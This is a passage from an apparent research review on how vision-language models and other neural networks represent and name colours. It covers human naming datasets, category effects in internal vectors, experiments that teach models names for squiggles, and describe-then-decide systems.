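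Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, tested 162 models that match words with images but do not write answers. Given the name of a food or plant, the models tended to pick colours close to those people chose. For some abstract words, they defaulted to blue. If a VLM does the same when it is unsure, it will use the word "blue" more often for difficult colours, and in an experiment on blue, the experimenter could mistake this habit for an effect of the colour category.

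Claude Opus 4.7 gave the clearest example of a model whose naming and choices disagreed. In each of 24 trials, it saw two versions of the ColorChecker, one with correct colours and one with a colour cast (a tint over the whole image). It named the tint correctly every time but picked the image with correct colours only 16 times. Its eight errors were split evenly between the two positions, so it was not simply favouring the first or second image.

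The model must have had enough information to identify the tint, but it often failed to use that information in its choice. It may sometimes have confused which image the question asked for. Yue and colleagues suggest the wording of the prompt or the model's sensitivity to red and green as possible causes, but do not settle on an explanation. A model that names a colour correctly may still not make the matching visual choice, so an experiment has to measure both naming and choice.

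Familiar images can also inflate a score. When the models estimated the colour temperature of the light, one Qwen3-VL model answered 5,500 kelvin for all 27 images. GPT-5.4 did much better, with an average error of 715 kelvin, but its error roughly doubled to 1,417 when random colours replaced the ColorChecker chart. Claude Opus 4.7's error fell from 978 to 752 with the same change. GPT-5.4 had probably relied on knowing what the chart should look like. A set of blues copied from a well-known experiment could help a model in the same way.

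### Human boundaries for comparison

In *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide human naming data that researchers can compare with a vision-language model's answers. They collected names for 600 colours from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Otjihimba, and kept 70,052 answers after removing errors and names that only one person had used. They used these answers to build a statistical model that estimates how likely speakers of each language are to use each name for any colour on a screen. The data and code are public.

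Greek is the most useful of these languages for a test with two blues. A researcher can find the colours that Greek speakers are equally likely to call *galazio* or *ble*, then check whether a VLM prompted in Greek switches names at the same colours. In Otjihimba, by contrast, the word *burou* covers colours that American English divides among nine names, including "light blue", "navy blue" and "teal".

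The boundaries are only a starting point, because everyone except the Otjihimba speakers took part on their own screens. The collection also has no Russian. In *Intergenerational differences in Russian color naming in the globalized era*, Griber, Mylonas and Paramei studied 1,927 Russian speakers who freely named colours from a set of 606. Researchers could use their answers to help locate the border between *siniy* and *goluboy* and, because the participants were aged 16 to 98, to check whether the border depends on age.

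Mylonas and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to translate colour names and then give the red, green and blue values of the best example of each. They found that accurate translations did not ensure accurate colours, and concluded that language models lack perceptual grounding. That conclusion is broad, given that they tested one model in 2025 and showed it no images, but the distinction between knowing a colour word and knowing which colours it names applies to any test that switches languages.

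### Broader tests of vision

The commercial models that Yue and colleagues tested now have successors, and broader vision tests give some idea of how VLMs are improving. According to *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), models have largely mastered older tests that cannot be passed without the images, although some perceptual weaknesses remain. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, from reading text in images to tracking objects.

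An experimenter cannot predict from such broad tests how well a new model will tell two similar blues apart, and would have to measure this first. If the model matched almost every pair correctly, the experimenter could reduce the colour differences until the model made some errors, as long as the reduction was the same for every pair, whether or not the two colours share a name.

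## Colour categories inside networks trained with and without language

If words change how a network represents colours, the change should appear in the network's internal vectors. To probe these representations, a researcher can show the network a series of blues in equal steps and calculate the distance from each vector to the next. If the distance is larger where the colour name changes, the network has stretched its colour space at that boundary.

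Few studies have measured exactly this. Most have asked whether a network groups colours as people do, which is possible without any stretching.

### Colour categories without captions

In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries and colleagues (2022) studied a network that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its last layer with one that sorted images by colour, trained only this new layer on a few narrow bands of hue, then tested it on all the hues in between. They repeated this many times, shifting the bands slightly each time.

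Most borders between groups stayed in roughly the same places when the bands moved, which suggested that the network had about seven colour categories. If it represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders should have moved with the bands. The pattern of shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on colour categories, and by 48% with a simulation in which borders moved freely. When ten people did a similar matching task, their borders largely agreed with the network's.

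The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hues in a human-like way. The colours in the photographs were therefore not enough to produce human-like categories, and the training task mattered too.

Training a network to recognise objects involves some language, because the network learns from labels that people have given to photographs. The labels name objects rather than colours, but a network could still learn something about yellow by learning to recognise lemons.

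In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) compared tasks that depend on human labels with tasks that do not. He used 24 networks from the Taskonomy collection. All have the same architecture and learned from the same roughly four million photographs, mostly of indoor scenes, but each learned a different visual task.

These networks cannot name colours, so Akbarinia trained a simple readout on their vectors to find the odd one out among four images. He then tested it on sets with no right answer, in which two images showed the same test colour and the other two showed the best examples of two categories, such as blue and green. If the readout picked the green image, he counted the test colour as closer to blue. He repeated this for every pair of eight categories to assign each test colour to one of them.

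Akbarinia compared the networks' colour categories with the names people gave 209 colour chips. The best network agreed with people on 82% of the chips and the worst on 16%, while guessing would give about 12.5%. Networks trained to classify objects did well, but those trained to find edges in a flat image were close to chance. Networks that estimated depth or found edges in three dimensions had moderately human-like categories, although neither task requires naming anything. Some human-like grouping of colours can therefore develop without language.

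However, this method finds borders in any colour space, because it assigns every colour to the nearest best example. Akbarinia got 68% agreement using only straight-line distances between colours in red, green and blue pixel values. When he counted only confident choices, agreement for the pixel values dropped to a third, while the networks' scores barely changed. This suggests that the networks separated the categories more clearly than the pixel values did, but the test did not compare equal colour differences within a category and across a boundary.

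### What captions add

Akbarinia also compared object-recognition networks with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The object-recognition networks agreed with people on up to 76% of the chips. CLIP's vision layers reached 89% when he tested them with the odd-one-out method, without any text. When CLIP chose between phrases such as "This is a blue shape", agreement rose to 95%.

The 95% figure measures naming, so the 89% figure is more relevant to whether captions change vision. CLIP's vision layers also resembled people more closely in which colours they categorised clearly. Their correlation with human naming consistency reached 0.63, compared with 0.35 for the object-recognition networks. The correlation between British and German speakers was 0.67. Akbarinia concludes that most of the categorical structure comes from vision and that colour words help to shape it during learning.

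Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, came closer to measuring stretching. They compared 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They showed each network patches that differed only in hue and calculated how easily the responses at each layer separated one hue from another.

Language strengthened small distinctions that were already present in networks trained without it, but it did not create new categories. It also made the networks agree with one another after little training and made their colour representations vary less from layer to layer. In the first layer, both kinds of network had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which the researchers attribute to efficient coding of the images.

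This result supports a limited effect of language. If it holds more generally, Russian captions could sharpen a border between *goluboy* and *siniy* only where vision already provided a weak one. But Gokan and Shapiro kept lightness constant, so they did not test that border. Their conference abstract has no effect sizes, so it is also unclear how much language strengthened the categories.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, examined individual units in CLIP's image encoder. The distribution of hues these units preferred closely matched the distribution of hues in ImageNet, a collection of photographs often used to train object-recognition networks (a correlation of 0.965). There is therefore no sign that captions greatly changed how many units prefer each hue. But counting units is an indirect measure, because a few units whose responses change sharply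 at the border between two colours could separate them better than many units whose responses change gradually.

### Large and small colour differences

Two comparisons of networks with human colour vision seem to disagree about CLIP. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab and colleagues tested about 50 vision encoders using 18 reference colours. For each reference, they used ΔE 2000 to define the region of colours that people cannot distinguish from it. They took 250 colours from inside the region and 250 from outside, then found which 250 of these 500 the encoder represented as most similar to the reference. The score was the number of colours in both the human and encoder sets, divided by the number in either set.

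The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. It had learned with language, but several other language-trained encoders were among the worst. Encoders that had learned from images without labels generally did well. The ranking provides little evidence about language in general, because it includes only five encoders that the researchers list as language-trained. They also describe one of these, the Perception Encoder, as self-supervised in the text, meaning that it learned from images alone.

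The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. An encoder that picked 250 of the 500 colours at random would get about 125 right and score 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 corresponds to only about 90 right. An encoder that represented nearby colours as similar should beat chance, since the human region surrounds the reference colour. The sampling or scoring may therefore have differed from the description.

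Ehab and colleagues describe a study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours. Only the CLIP models matched the fine structure of the human judgements.

Both findings can be true because Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared the overall arrangement of colours, while Ehab and colleagues compared the smallest detectable differences around individual colours. Suppose people notice a change of 1 unit in hue but need 3 units in saturation, while an encoder is equally sensitive to both. Around any one colour, the shades that people cannot distinguish form a long ellipse, while the encoder's form a circle, so the two regions match badly. But two colours that differ by 40 units in hue and 6 in saturation are about 40 hue units apart for both people and the encoder. The encoder could therefore arrange colours much as people do and still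 have different thresholds.

"Fine" here refers to the detail of the arrangement, not to small colour differences. Kawakita and colleagues used a strict test of this detail to compare people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023). An algorithm must pair the colours in one set with those in the other, using the distances among the colours in each set and no labels saying which colour is which. If a model only places reds near oranges and far from blues, the algorithm may match the general regions but mix up individual reds.

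The results also depend on how the vectors are read. Ehab and colleagues compared whole vectors, so features unrelated to colour could influence the result. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* used a trained readout, which can give more weight to the features that distinguish colours. It found a human-like pattern of thresholds in networks trained on tasks such as object recognition and matching images with text. A VLM's language model also learns which image features to use, so distances between whole vectors may underestimate how well the VLM can tell colours apart.

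Neither Ehab and colleagues nor Wickramanayaka and Oizumi tested for a category effect. A network could match human thresholds or the overall human arrangement without extra separation at the borders between colour names. Ehab and colleagues found particularly poor agreement for blues in nearly all encoders, so spacing colours by ΔE is especially risky in tests that use blues.

### Colour words in text models

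Text models provide different evidence because they learn how people use colour words without any colour input. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo gave five text models and one VLM descriptions, such as "dark green", that people had written for particular colours in ten languages. At each layer, they compared the distances between the models' vectors for these descriptions with the distances between the corresponding colours in CIELAB.

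A score of 1 would mean the two sets of distances had the same pattern. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the text models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layer, which was usually one of the first. Scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", gave peak scores three to four times as high as those without one, such as "dull teal".

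Agreement between languages, measured on a similar scale, also fell during processing, from 0.56 to 0.71 before the first layer to between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last. Models that followed each language's colour boundaries would produce this decline, but so would differences in grammar or in how people describe things. The data include only 200 Russian descriptions, and the researchers did not test the border between *goluboy* and *siniy*.

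In a blog post, *The Shape of Blue*, an independent researcher described giving Llama 3.1 Russian and English terms for blues and checking whether a flat boundary could perfectly separate the light terms from the dark ones. It could in 81% of layers (26 of 32) for Russian and 40% for English. The researcher wrote that a paper was under peer review, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

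The difference may come from spelling. The researcher was surprised that *svetlo-siniy* ("light *siniy*") fell on the dark side, but it contains the word *siniy*, so a model that groups similar strings would put it there too. In English, "light blue" and "dark blue" share the word "blue", which would make the two groups harder to separate. The researcher also does not say in the post how many terms the test used. With few terms and thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate any two groups, so the result depends heavily on how strict the test was.

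Jon-Paul Cacioli showed in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* that the form of the input can matter in this way. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences and measured the distances between their vectors in six text models. Distances between numbers tend to follow the differences between their logarithms, so 4 and 5 are further apart than 19 and 20. In every model, Cacioli predicted the distances better when he added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 10, where numbers gain a second digit.

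On average, crossing 10 explained an extra 5% to 27% of the variation in distance, depending on the model. Crossing 15, where the number of digits stays the same, had no such effect. At 100, the effect was about 4 to 13 times as large as at 10. Llama 3 showed the effect at 10 although it reads both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so the effect does not require a change in the number of tokens. Only two of the six models could reliably label numbers as having one digit or two.

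Cacioli found no effect at about 22°C, which he used as the border between cold and hot, and concluded that knowing the words was not enough to produce one. The comparison is not quite a fair one, however, because the number of digits changes at exactly 10, while the border between hot and cold depends on whether someone is talking about a room or a cup of tea. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so the written numbers lost a minus sign and gained a digit at 10. Those changes in form could have hidden a small effect of the words.

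A similar problem could affect colours. A text model that receives colours as codes may respond to a change in the characters of the code. A vision model does not read such codes, but pixel values can also change abruptly, for example when one of the three colour channels reaches its maximum. If such a change fell near the border between two colour names, an experimenter could mistake its effect for an effect of language.

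### Networks compared with brains

In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to test whether training with language makes networks more like human vision. They compared three networks with the same architecture. MoCo was trained only on images, ResNet-50 on images with one-word labels, and CLIP on images with captions. For every pair of objects, they measured how different each network's vectors were and how different the activity was in a brain area involved in recognising objects.

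In all four sets of brain scans, CLIP explained some of the activity that the other two networks did not. This advantage was stronger in the left half of the brain, the side more involved in language. The effect was similar in deaf people who named pictures in sign language and hearing people who named them aloud, so it did not depend on speech.

The researchers then studied 33 stroke patients. In those with more damage to the connection between the left visual area and the left angular gyrus, a region involved in language, brain activity resembled CLIP less and MoCo more. The condition of this connection correlated positively with the match to CLIP (0.41) and negatively with the match to MoCo (−0.50). The corresponding connection on the right showed no such relationship.

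The stroke data link CLIP's advantage to a connection between vision and language in people, which a comparison of networks alone could not do. They also suggest that language continues to affect the visual area in adulthood, although the brain may instead have reorganised itself after the stroke. But strokes do not damage connections at random, and the researchers found the relationship for connections to only one of the six language regions they examined.

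The evidence about colour is indirect. The patients saw grey photographs of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was typically red, which tested their memory for the colours of familiar things rather than their ability to tell shades apart. The other scans also used pictures of objects, so none of the results show that language increases the distance in colour space between shades on either side of a boundary between colour names.

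### What differs besides language

CLIP and an object-recognition network trained on ImageNet differ in their training images as well as in language. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, over 250 times as many as the roughly 1.5 million photographs in ImageNet. The extra variety could have improved CLIP's colour categories even if the captions had never mentioned colour. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues that trained a CLIP-style network and an image-only network on the same collection. With the images matched, the CLIP-style network's advantage in explaining brain activity was smaller, and what remained was mostly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

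CLIP also differs from object-recognition networks in its training objective. It has to find the right caption for an image, while they only have to choose a label. Among the Taskonomy networks, which share the same images and architecture, changing the training task moved agreement with human colour names from 16% to 82%, a much larger difference than the 13 percentage points between the best object-recognition network and CLIP's vision layers.

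Captions can also teach a network skills unrelated to colour categories, such as reading. Arias and colleagues showed CLIP colour words printed in a different colour, such as "green" in red letters on a white background, and asked for the colour of the letters. CLIP gave the letters' colour for 17% of the images and the written word for 81%. Some units in its image encoder responded to a particular colour, others to its written name, and a few to both. A network trained with captions may therefore differ from one trained without them because it can read, even if both represent plain patches of colour in the same way.

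How much architecture matters is less clear. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that architecture and size had almost no effect on how well networks matched human similarity judgements, while the training data and objective mattered much more. But Gokan and Shapiro found different early colour categories in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. Architecture could affect colour categories even if it makes little difference to judgements of objects.

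Two networks with the same data, objective and architecture can also differ because they started from different random weights. Akbarinia trained his readout five times on each network and got nearly identical results, so the readout was reliable. But he had only one copy of each network, and another training run might have produced different categories. A comparison needs several copies of each type to show that the types differ by more than the normal variation between training runs.

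Tomasello and colleagues' simulation of colour learning avoided most of these problems by copying the same network and teaching the copies different words. A researcher could do the same with a real encoder by training two copies on the same photographs, with captions that differed only in their colour words. One set of captions could put the border between two words for blue at a lighter shade than the other set did. Both sets would have the same number of colour words and about the same amount of text. If each copy became most sensitive to colour differences at the border used in its captions, the researcher could attribute the difference between the copies to the words.

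### From vectors to answers

Even a real category effect in a network's vectors might not change its answers. In the networks Akbarinia tested, agreement with human colour categories was never highest in the last layer. It usually peaked in the middle layers and then fell, though less in CLIP. A VLM that used only the encoder's last layer might therefore receive a weaker category effect than a researcher had measured in earlier layers.

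Cacioli tested whether the categories he found affected a model's answers. While Llama 3 was comparing two numbers, he shifted its vectors along the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.62 on the scale he used. At layer 16, where the stretching at the boundary was stronger, it changed confidence by only 0.02, so the answer barely depended on the category there even though the vectors clearly contained it.

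The stretching may still matter in other ways. Five of the six models were more confident when the two numbers fell on opposite sides of 10, even after Cacioli allowed for the distance between them. But the four models that could do the task were right at least 99.9% of the time, so the boundary could hardly have improved their accuracy. He also tried the intervention on only one model.

A trained readout cannot settle the matter either. Loyola and colleagues used a readout of vectors from one layer of Mistral 7B to tell descriptions of warm colours from those of cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. This shows that the vectors contained the information, but not that Mistral would have used it, because the readout is a separate program and may rely on features that the model ignores.

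Conversely, a network can represent a difference that its words do not bring out. In *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that match images with text, using 23,040 generated pictures of objects in 12 hues. They identified a picture's hue more reliably by comparing the picture with example images than with the hue's name. They then adjusted the vector for each name in the direction that separated images of that hue from the rest. This raised average accuracy from 60% to 81% without changing the image vectors.

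In a test with two blues, the model's vectors may separate the shades well even if the words "light blue" and "dark blue" fit them poorly. A wrong answer in words is therefore not enough to show that the model's vision is at fault.

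## Giving a model a name for what it sees

A vision-language model's internal vectors can contain the information needed to match two images even when its answer is wrong. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information is lost before the model answers. They connected each of four vision encoders, unchanged, to the same language model. One task used two photographs of the same scene, taken from different angles or in different light. The first had one dot on it and the second had four lettered dots. The model had to identify which lettered dot marked the same spot as the dot in the first photograph.

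When the researchers skipped the language model and picked the dot whose encoder vector was most similar to the reference dot's, the best encoder was right 82% of the time. The full model built on that encoder was right 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every encoder did better alone than in the full model on all six tasks.

The image vectors remained informative through most of the language model's layers, but the model gave a similar mix of letters when the images were blank, which suggests that it mostly ignored the images. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) tested two VLMs on three visual attributes and also traced most errors to a failure to use visual information. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about surface slant, which varies continuously, as colour does.

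In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model matches things in two images by comparing its words for them. When it has no words for them, they argue, it compares vague or invented descriptions instead, and fails. Because they tested this by teaching models new names, their study is the closest causal evidence that names affect visual matching in VLMs.

### One task, three readings

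In each trial, the first image has a reference point marked "REF" and the second has four candidate points, marked A to D. Shahgir and colleagues measured performance in three ways. For a direct answer, they started the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so that it had to give a letter immediately. For a step-by-step answer, the model wrote out its reasoning first. For a representation probe, they compared the model's internal vectors for a small square around each marked point and picked the candidate whose vectors were most similar to the reference's.

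The researchers used three kinds of material. The first was photographs of objects, with parts that have common names, such as a bicycle pedal, and parts that don't, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem. The second was ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and "squiggles", which a program drew by running a curve through random points. The third was faces of celebrities the model could name and computer-generated faces of people who do not exist.

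Qwen3-VL-8B's results, as percentages of correct matches, were as follows.

| Material | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Representation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

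The problem is clearest with squiggles. The vectors supported 86.1% accuracy, but the model's direct answers were right only 57.1% of the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy fell to 37.7%, removing about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Writing out the reasoning did not reduce accuracy with common shapes, so the drop must have something to do with describing squiggles. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B called the reference a "tangled mass" with a roof-like top, which could fit many squiggles, and chose the candidate it had described in the same way.

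Writing helped with object parts, especially those with names. The model would name the reference and each candidate, then look for a candidate with the same name as the reference. This could go wrong if it gave two candidates the same name. In a trial with two cars, Qwen3-VL-2B described both B and D as the top of the rear window and chose B without comparing them further. B was at the bottom of the window.

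### Are names the cause?

Things with and without names differ in other ways too. A star and a circle look much less alike than two squiggles do. This is reflected in the probe, which does not use the model's answer but still did better with common shapes and recognised faces. When Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the people, its direct answers about faces were 18.2 percentage points better and the probe's were 18.7 points better, so the whole advantage was already in the vectors. Learning celebrities' names may have made their faces more distinct there, but seeing many photographs of them could have done so without names.

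For object parts, names made more difference to the answers (13.5 points) than to the probe (7.0 points). Names could therefore have an effect after the visual vectors, though the two kinds of part may also differ in how easy they are to locate.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, repeated the shape test with squiggles and nameable outlines of the same size and line thickness. He also questioned the probe. It is given the candidates' locations, whereas the model has to find them. Because the correct squiggle is an exact copy of the reference, a probe can also succeed by detecting identical pixels. In his version of the test, the vectors leaving the vision encoder already supported near-perfect matching.

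Zhang therefore trained a probe on the vector from which the model produces its answer. For squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly and the probe answered 64%. Both scored higher on nameable shapes, but the gap between them changed by only 1.8 points. Names made matching easier but did not help the model use more of the information available in that vector. This weakens Shahgir and colleagues' explanation of the gap, but not their finding that models match nameable things better.

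The model also did not always use a shape's name when it answered directly, even when it could name the shape. Zhang tested separately whether it could name the reference shape and whether it could find the letter next to a named shape. Doing one after the other would have given about 82% correct answers, but the model scored 63% when it had to do both at once.

Evidence from larger commercial models is mixed. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether one image was a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of photographs and 92.3% of sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 92.7% and 86.5%. But photographs also contain more detail than sketches, so written characters make a fairer comparison. Both models did worse on handwritten English letters, which have familiar names, than on characters from 50 scripts, many of them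 rare. They scored about 68% on the English letters and 76% to 77% on the others.

Names may even interfere with this task, since an N on its side looks like a Z. But Qiu and colleagues found that models did better on familiar scripts, such as Latin, than on unfamiliar ones, such as Grantha.

### Teaching names for squiggles

The naming experiment avoids many of these problems because the squiggles stay the same and only the model's training changes. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma3-4B to name squiggles using one of three sets of ten names: ordinary nouns such as "anchor", human names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

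During training, the models named squiggles, confirmed or rejected a name, and chose the right name from a list. They also identified which of two squiggles had a given name and answered questions about what the names meant. Every exercise used a single image with at most two squiggles, so the models never practised matching across images. The researchers then tested them on the original matching task and had them answer directly.

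| Model | Before training | Random strings | Human names | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 30.5% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases. Even random strings more than doubled both models' scores, so the names did not need to mean anything. It is less clear what makes a good name, since ordinary nouns worked best for Qwen and random strings for Gemma. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in a name may matter, but Gemma did best with the longest names and Qwen with the shortest.

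When the models wrote out their reasoning, they used the new names. Qwen, for instance, identified both the reference and candidate D as a stack of bricks, so it chose D. The researchers looked for names behind the direct answers using the logit lens, which converts the vector at any layer into the word it would produce if it were the model's final output. For part of a star, for example, Gemma3-12B's early layers gave unrelated words, and later layers gave "pointed" and finally "star".

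They compared the words for two shapes by calculating

distance = 1 − (number of words the shapes share) / (number of different words in total)

If the words for one shape are "star", "pointed" and "five" and the words for another are "circle", "round" and "five", the shapes share one word out of five, so the distance is 0.8. Before training, the sets of words for squiggles were more alike than those for common shapes. Name training removed this difference in Qwen, and the kinds of name that made the words most distinct also produced the highest accuracy. This fits the idea that Qwen matched squiggles by name, but a correlation across three kinds of name is limited evidence.

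The training may have taught the model more than names. In one exercise, it answered questions such as "Which object is the arrow, A or B?" It therefore practised finding a particular squiggle and giving its letter, which is half of the matching task, although it did not have to compare two squiggles. The untrained models had no such practice. A fairer comparison would use another copy of the model, trained on the same squiggles and letters without names.

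### Training the comparison itself

Shahgir and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of images and no names. On new squiggles of the same complexity, both reached 98.7%. The logit lens found less distinct words for different squiggles than it did after training with ordinary nouns, but Qwen's accuracy was higher (98.7% compared with 86.0%). Training with names was therefore one way to improve matching, but the models could also improve without it.

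The skill carried over to mazes, which are straight lines on a grid and look nothing like squiggles. On medium-sized mazes, Qwen's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma's from 31.9% to 99.3%. On the largest mazes, Qwen reached 62.8% and Gemma 81.1%. The models had never learned names for these mazes, so they must have become better at comparing images, or at least at describing unfamiliar ones consistently.

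The results for object parts are harder to explain by visual comparison alone. After training on squiggles, Qwen improved by 15.7 points on parts with names but only 5.7 on parts without them. If the training had taught only visual comparison, Qwen should have improved about equally on both. Perhaps it also became better at using names it had already learned.

Zhang's experiments suggest why matching training works. The encoder processes each image separately, so any comparison must happen in the language model, through attention heads, which pass information from one position to another. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that connect the second image to the first. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised its accuracy on object parts from 43% to 71%. Training other heads also helped, but by 3 to 4 points less. For these photographs, much of the model's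 original difficulty was in comparing the images, and it could learn to do this better without new words.

### What the naming experiment leaves open

Shahgir and colleagues gave each squiggle its own name, so their experiment shows that distinct names help a model tell things apart. A category effect also depends on what happens when two things share a name. Suppose two of the four squiggles in a trial are called "cup" and the other two "brick". A model that compares only names would narrow the choice to two and guess, scoring 50%. Qwen3-VL-2B started at 29%, so its overall score could rise even if it became worse at telling one "cup" from the other.

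The informative measure would be how often the model chooses correctly between two squiggles with the same name, before and after it learns the name. Qwen3-VL-8B would suit this test better than the smaller models, which started so close to chance that their accuracy had little room to fall.

The squiggles also do not form a continuous series. A program drew each one separately, so there is no category boundary to test. Two neighbouring blues, by contrast, may differ by less than the model can detect, and learning their names might not change that.

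It is also uncertain whether the names themselves mattered. The representation probe also became more accurate after the models learned names, and in Qwen it improved at every layer. The training therefore changed how the models represented the squiggles as well as what they called them. Any task that required telling the squiggles apart might have had the same effect, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory would suggest. Human training studies that teach names and categories together have the same problem.

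To test whether the names themselves help, researchers could train a copy of the model to sort the squiggles into ten groups through a separate output that produces no text. If this copy matched squiggles as well as the one trained with names, the benefit would come from learning to classify, but if it did worse, the names would have added something. An experiment with invented colour words would need the same control.

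*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) provides evidence that words can change visual vectors without any training. The researchers put a short instruction before an image of simple coloured shapes and measured how strongly the vectors for each shape represented its colour and form. "Focus on the color of each object in the image" strengthened the colour part of the vectors compared with a prompt that only described the shapes, and an instruction to focus on shape strengthened the shape part. When the researchers removed these changes, the model became less confident in its answers.

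This resembles the temporary effect Lupyan proposed for people, in which an active word changes how they represent what they are looking at. But the instruction directed the model to colour in general without naming one, and the images used only six colours that were easy to tell apart. A stronger "blue" component could make two blues more alike or leave the difference between them unchanged.

### New names for familiar things

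Unlike the squiggles, which had no names before the experiment, every blue already has at least one. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested whether an existing name matters by giving invented names to 90 things. A third were familiar, such as a chair they called a "blomwich", a third combined familiar things, and a third were entirely new. They showed five VLMs each thing with its invented name, among other captioned images, and then asked the models to name an altered version of it.

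All five models used the invented names least for familiar things and most for new ones. GPT-4o Mini favoured the usual names especially strongly. If an experimenter introduces a new word for some blues, a model may therefore keep calling them "blue", or it may use the new word in its answers while the old one still influences its comparisons.

The researchers also altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by deforming the object or removing its parts. Thirty people made 2,400 judgements, on a scale from 1 to 7, of whether the original name still fitted. By the tenth step, people's average rating was below 3 when the object had lost parts or its shape had changed, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

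Part of this difference came from the model's tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL two completely different objects, the model still gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. Asking a model whether a name fits could therefore put the boundary in the wrong place. Having the model choose between two names would be safer.

A model may also learn a new name for one purpose but not for another. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) took two models that can produce both text and images and trained them to draw invented people from their names. The models drew features such as hair and eye colour accurately, but did little better than guessing when asked about the same features in words. The training changed only the language model inside each system, so the language model had learned what the people looked like but could not put it into words. Likewise, a model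 that can produce the right blue when given a new word might fail to use that word when it sees the blue.

A model shown one blue square with a new colour word could also reasonably take the word to mean "square". When Tür and colleagues changed only an object's colour, most models still accepted its invented name, as people did. To teach a colour word, the training examples would need to vary in shape while their colour stayed within the new category.

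## Systems that describe an image before deciding

A colour word affects a decision most directly when a system writes it down and then relies on it. In some describe-then-decide systems, one model describes the image and a second model decides from the text alone. In others, the second model gets both the description and the image. A single model can also write a description before it answers, with the image still in its context.

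### Deciding from the text alone

Suppose one model labels each blue separately as *siniy* or *goluboy*, and a second model picks the candidate with the same label as the reference colour. Together they form a label-only observer. With the naming rates used earlier, they would score 0.50 on two shades of *siniy* and 0.82 on a pair that crosses the border. That is a category effect of 32 percentage points, however well the first model's vision encoder separates the shades.

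Richer descriptions shrink this effect. Suppose the describing model can also write "dark *siniy*" and "light *goluboy*", and uses the four terms for three shades at these rates:

| Shade | Dark *siniy* | *Siniy* | *Goluboy* | Light *goluboy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Middle | 15% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Lightest | 0% | 10% | 75% | 15% |

If the second model looks only for exact matches, the system now scores 0.67 on the darkest and middle shades and 0.72 on the middle and lightest. The category effect falls from 32 points to about 6. The extra terms help with the two shades of *siniy*, but they make the border pair harder because the same shade more often gets two different descriptions.

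A phrase such as "slightly greenish light blue" reduces the effect further, and a caption that gave accurate pixel values could remove it altogether. But the describing model has to use its phrases consistently. If it chooses at random between "navy", "dark blue" and "deep blue" for one shade, and between "sky blue", "light blue" and "pale blue" for another, exact matching gives only 0.67, even though the two shades never share a phrase. A language model should do better than exact matching, because it has learned that navy is a dark blue. Consistency could still be a problem in practice, since Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that models with larger colour vocabularies were often less consistent.

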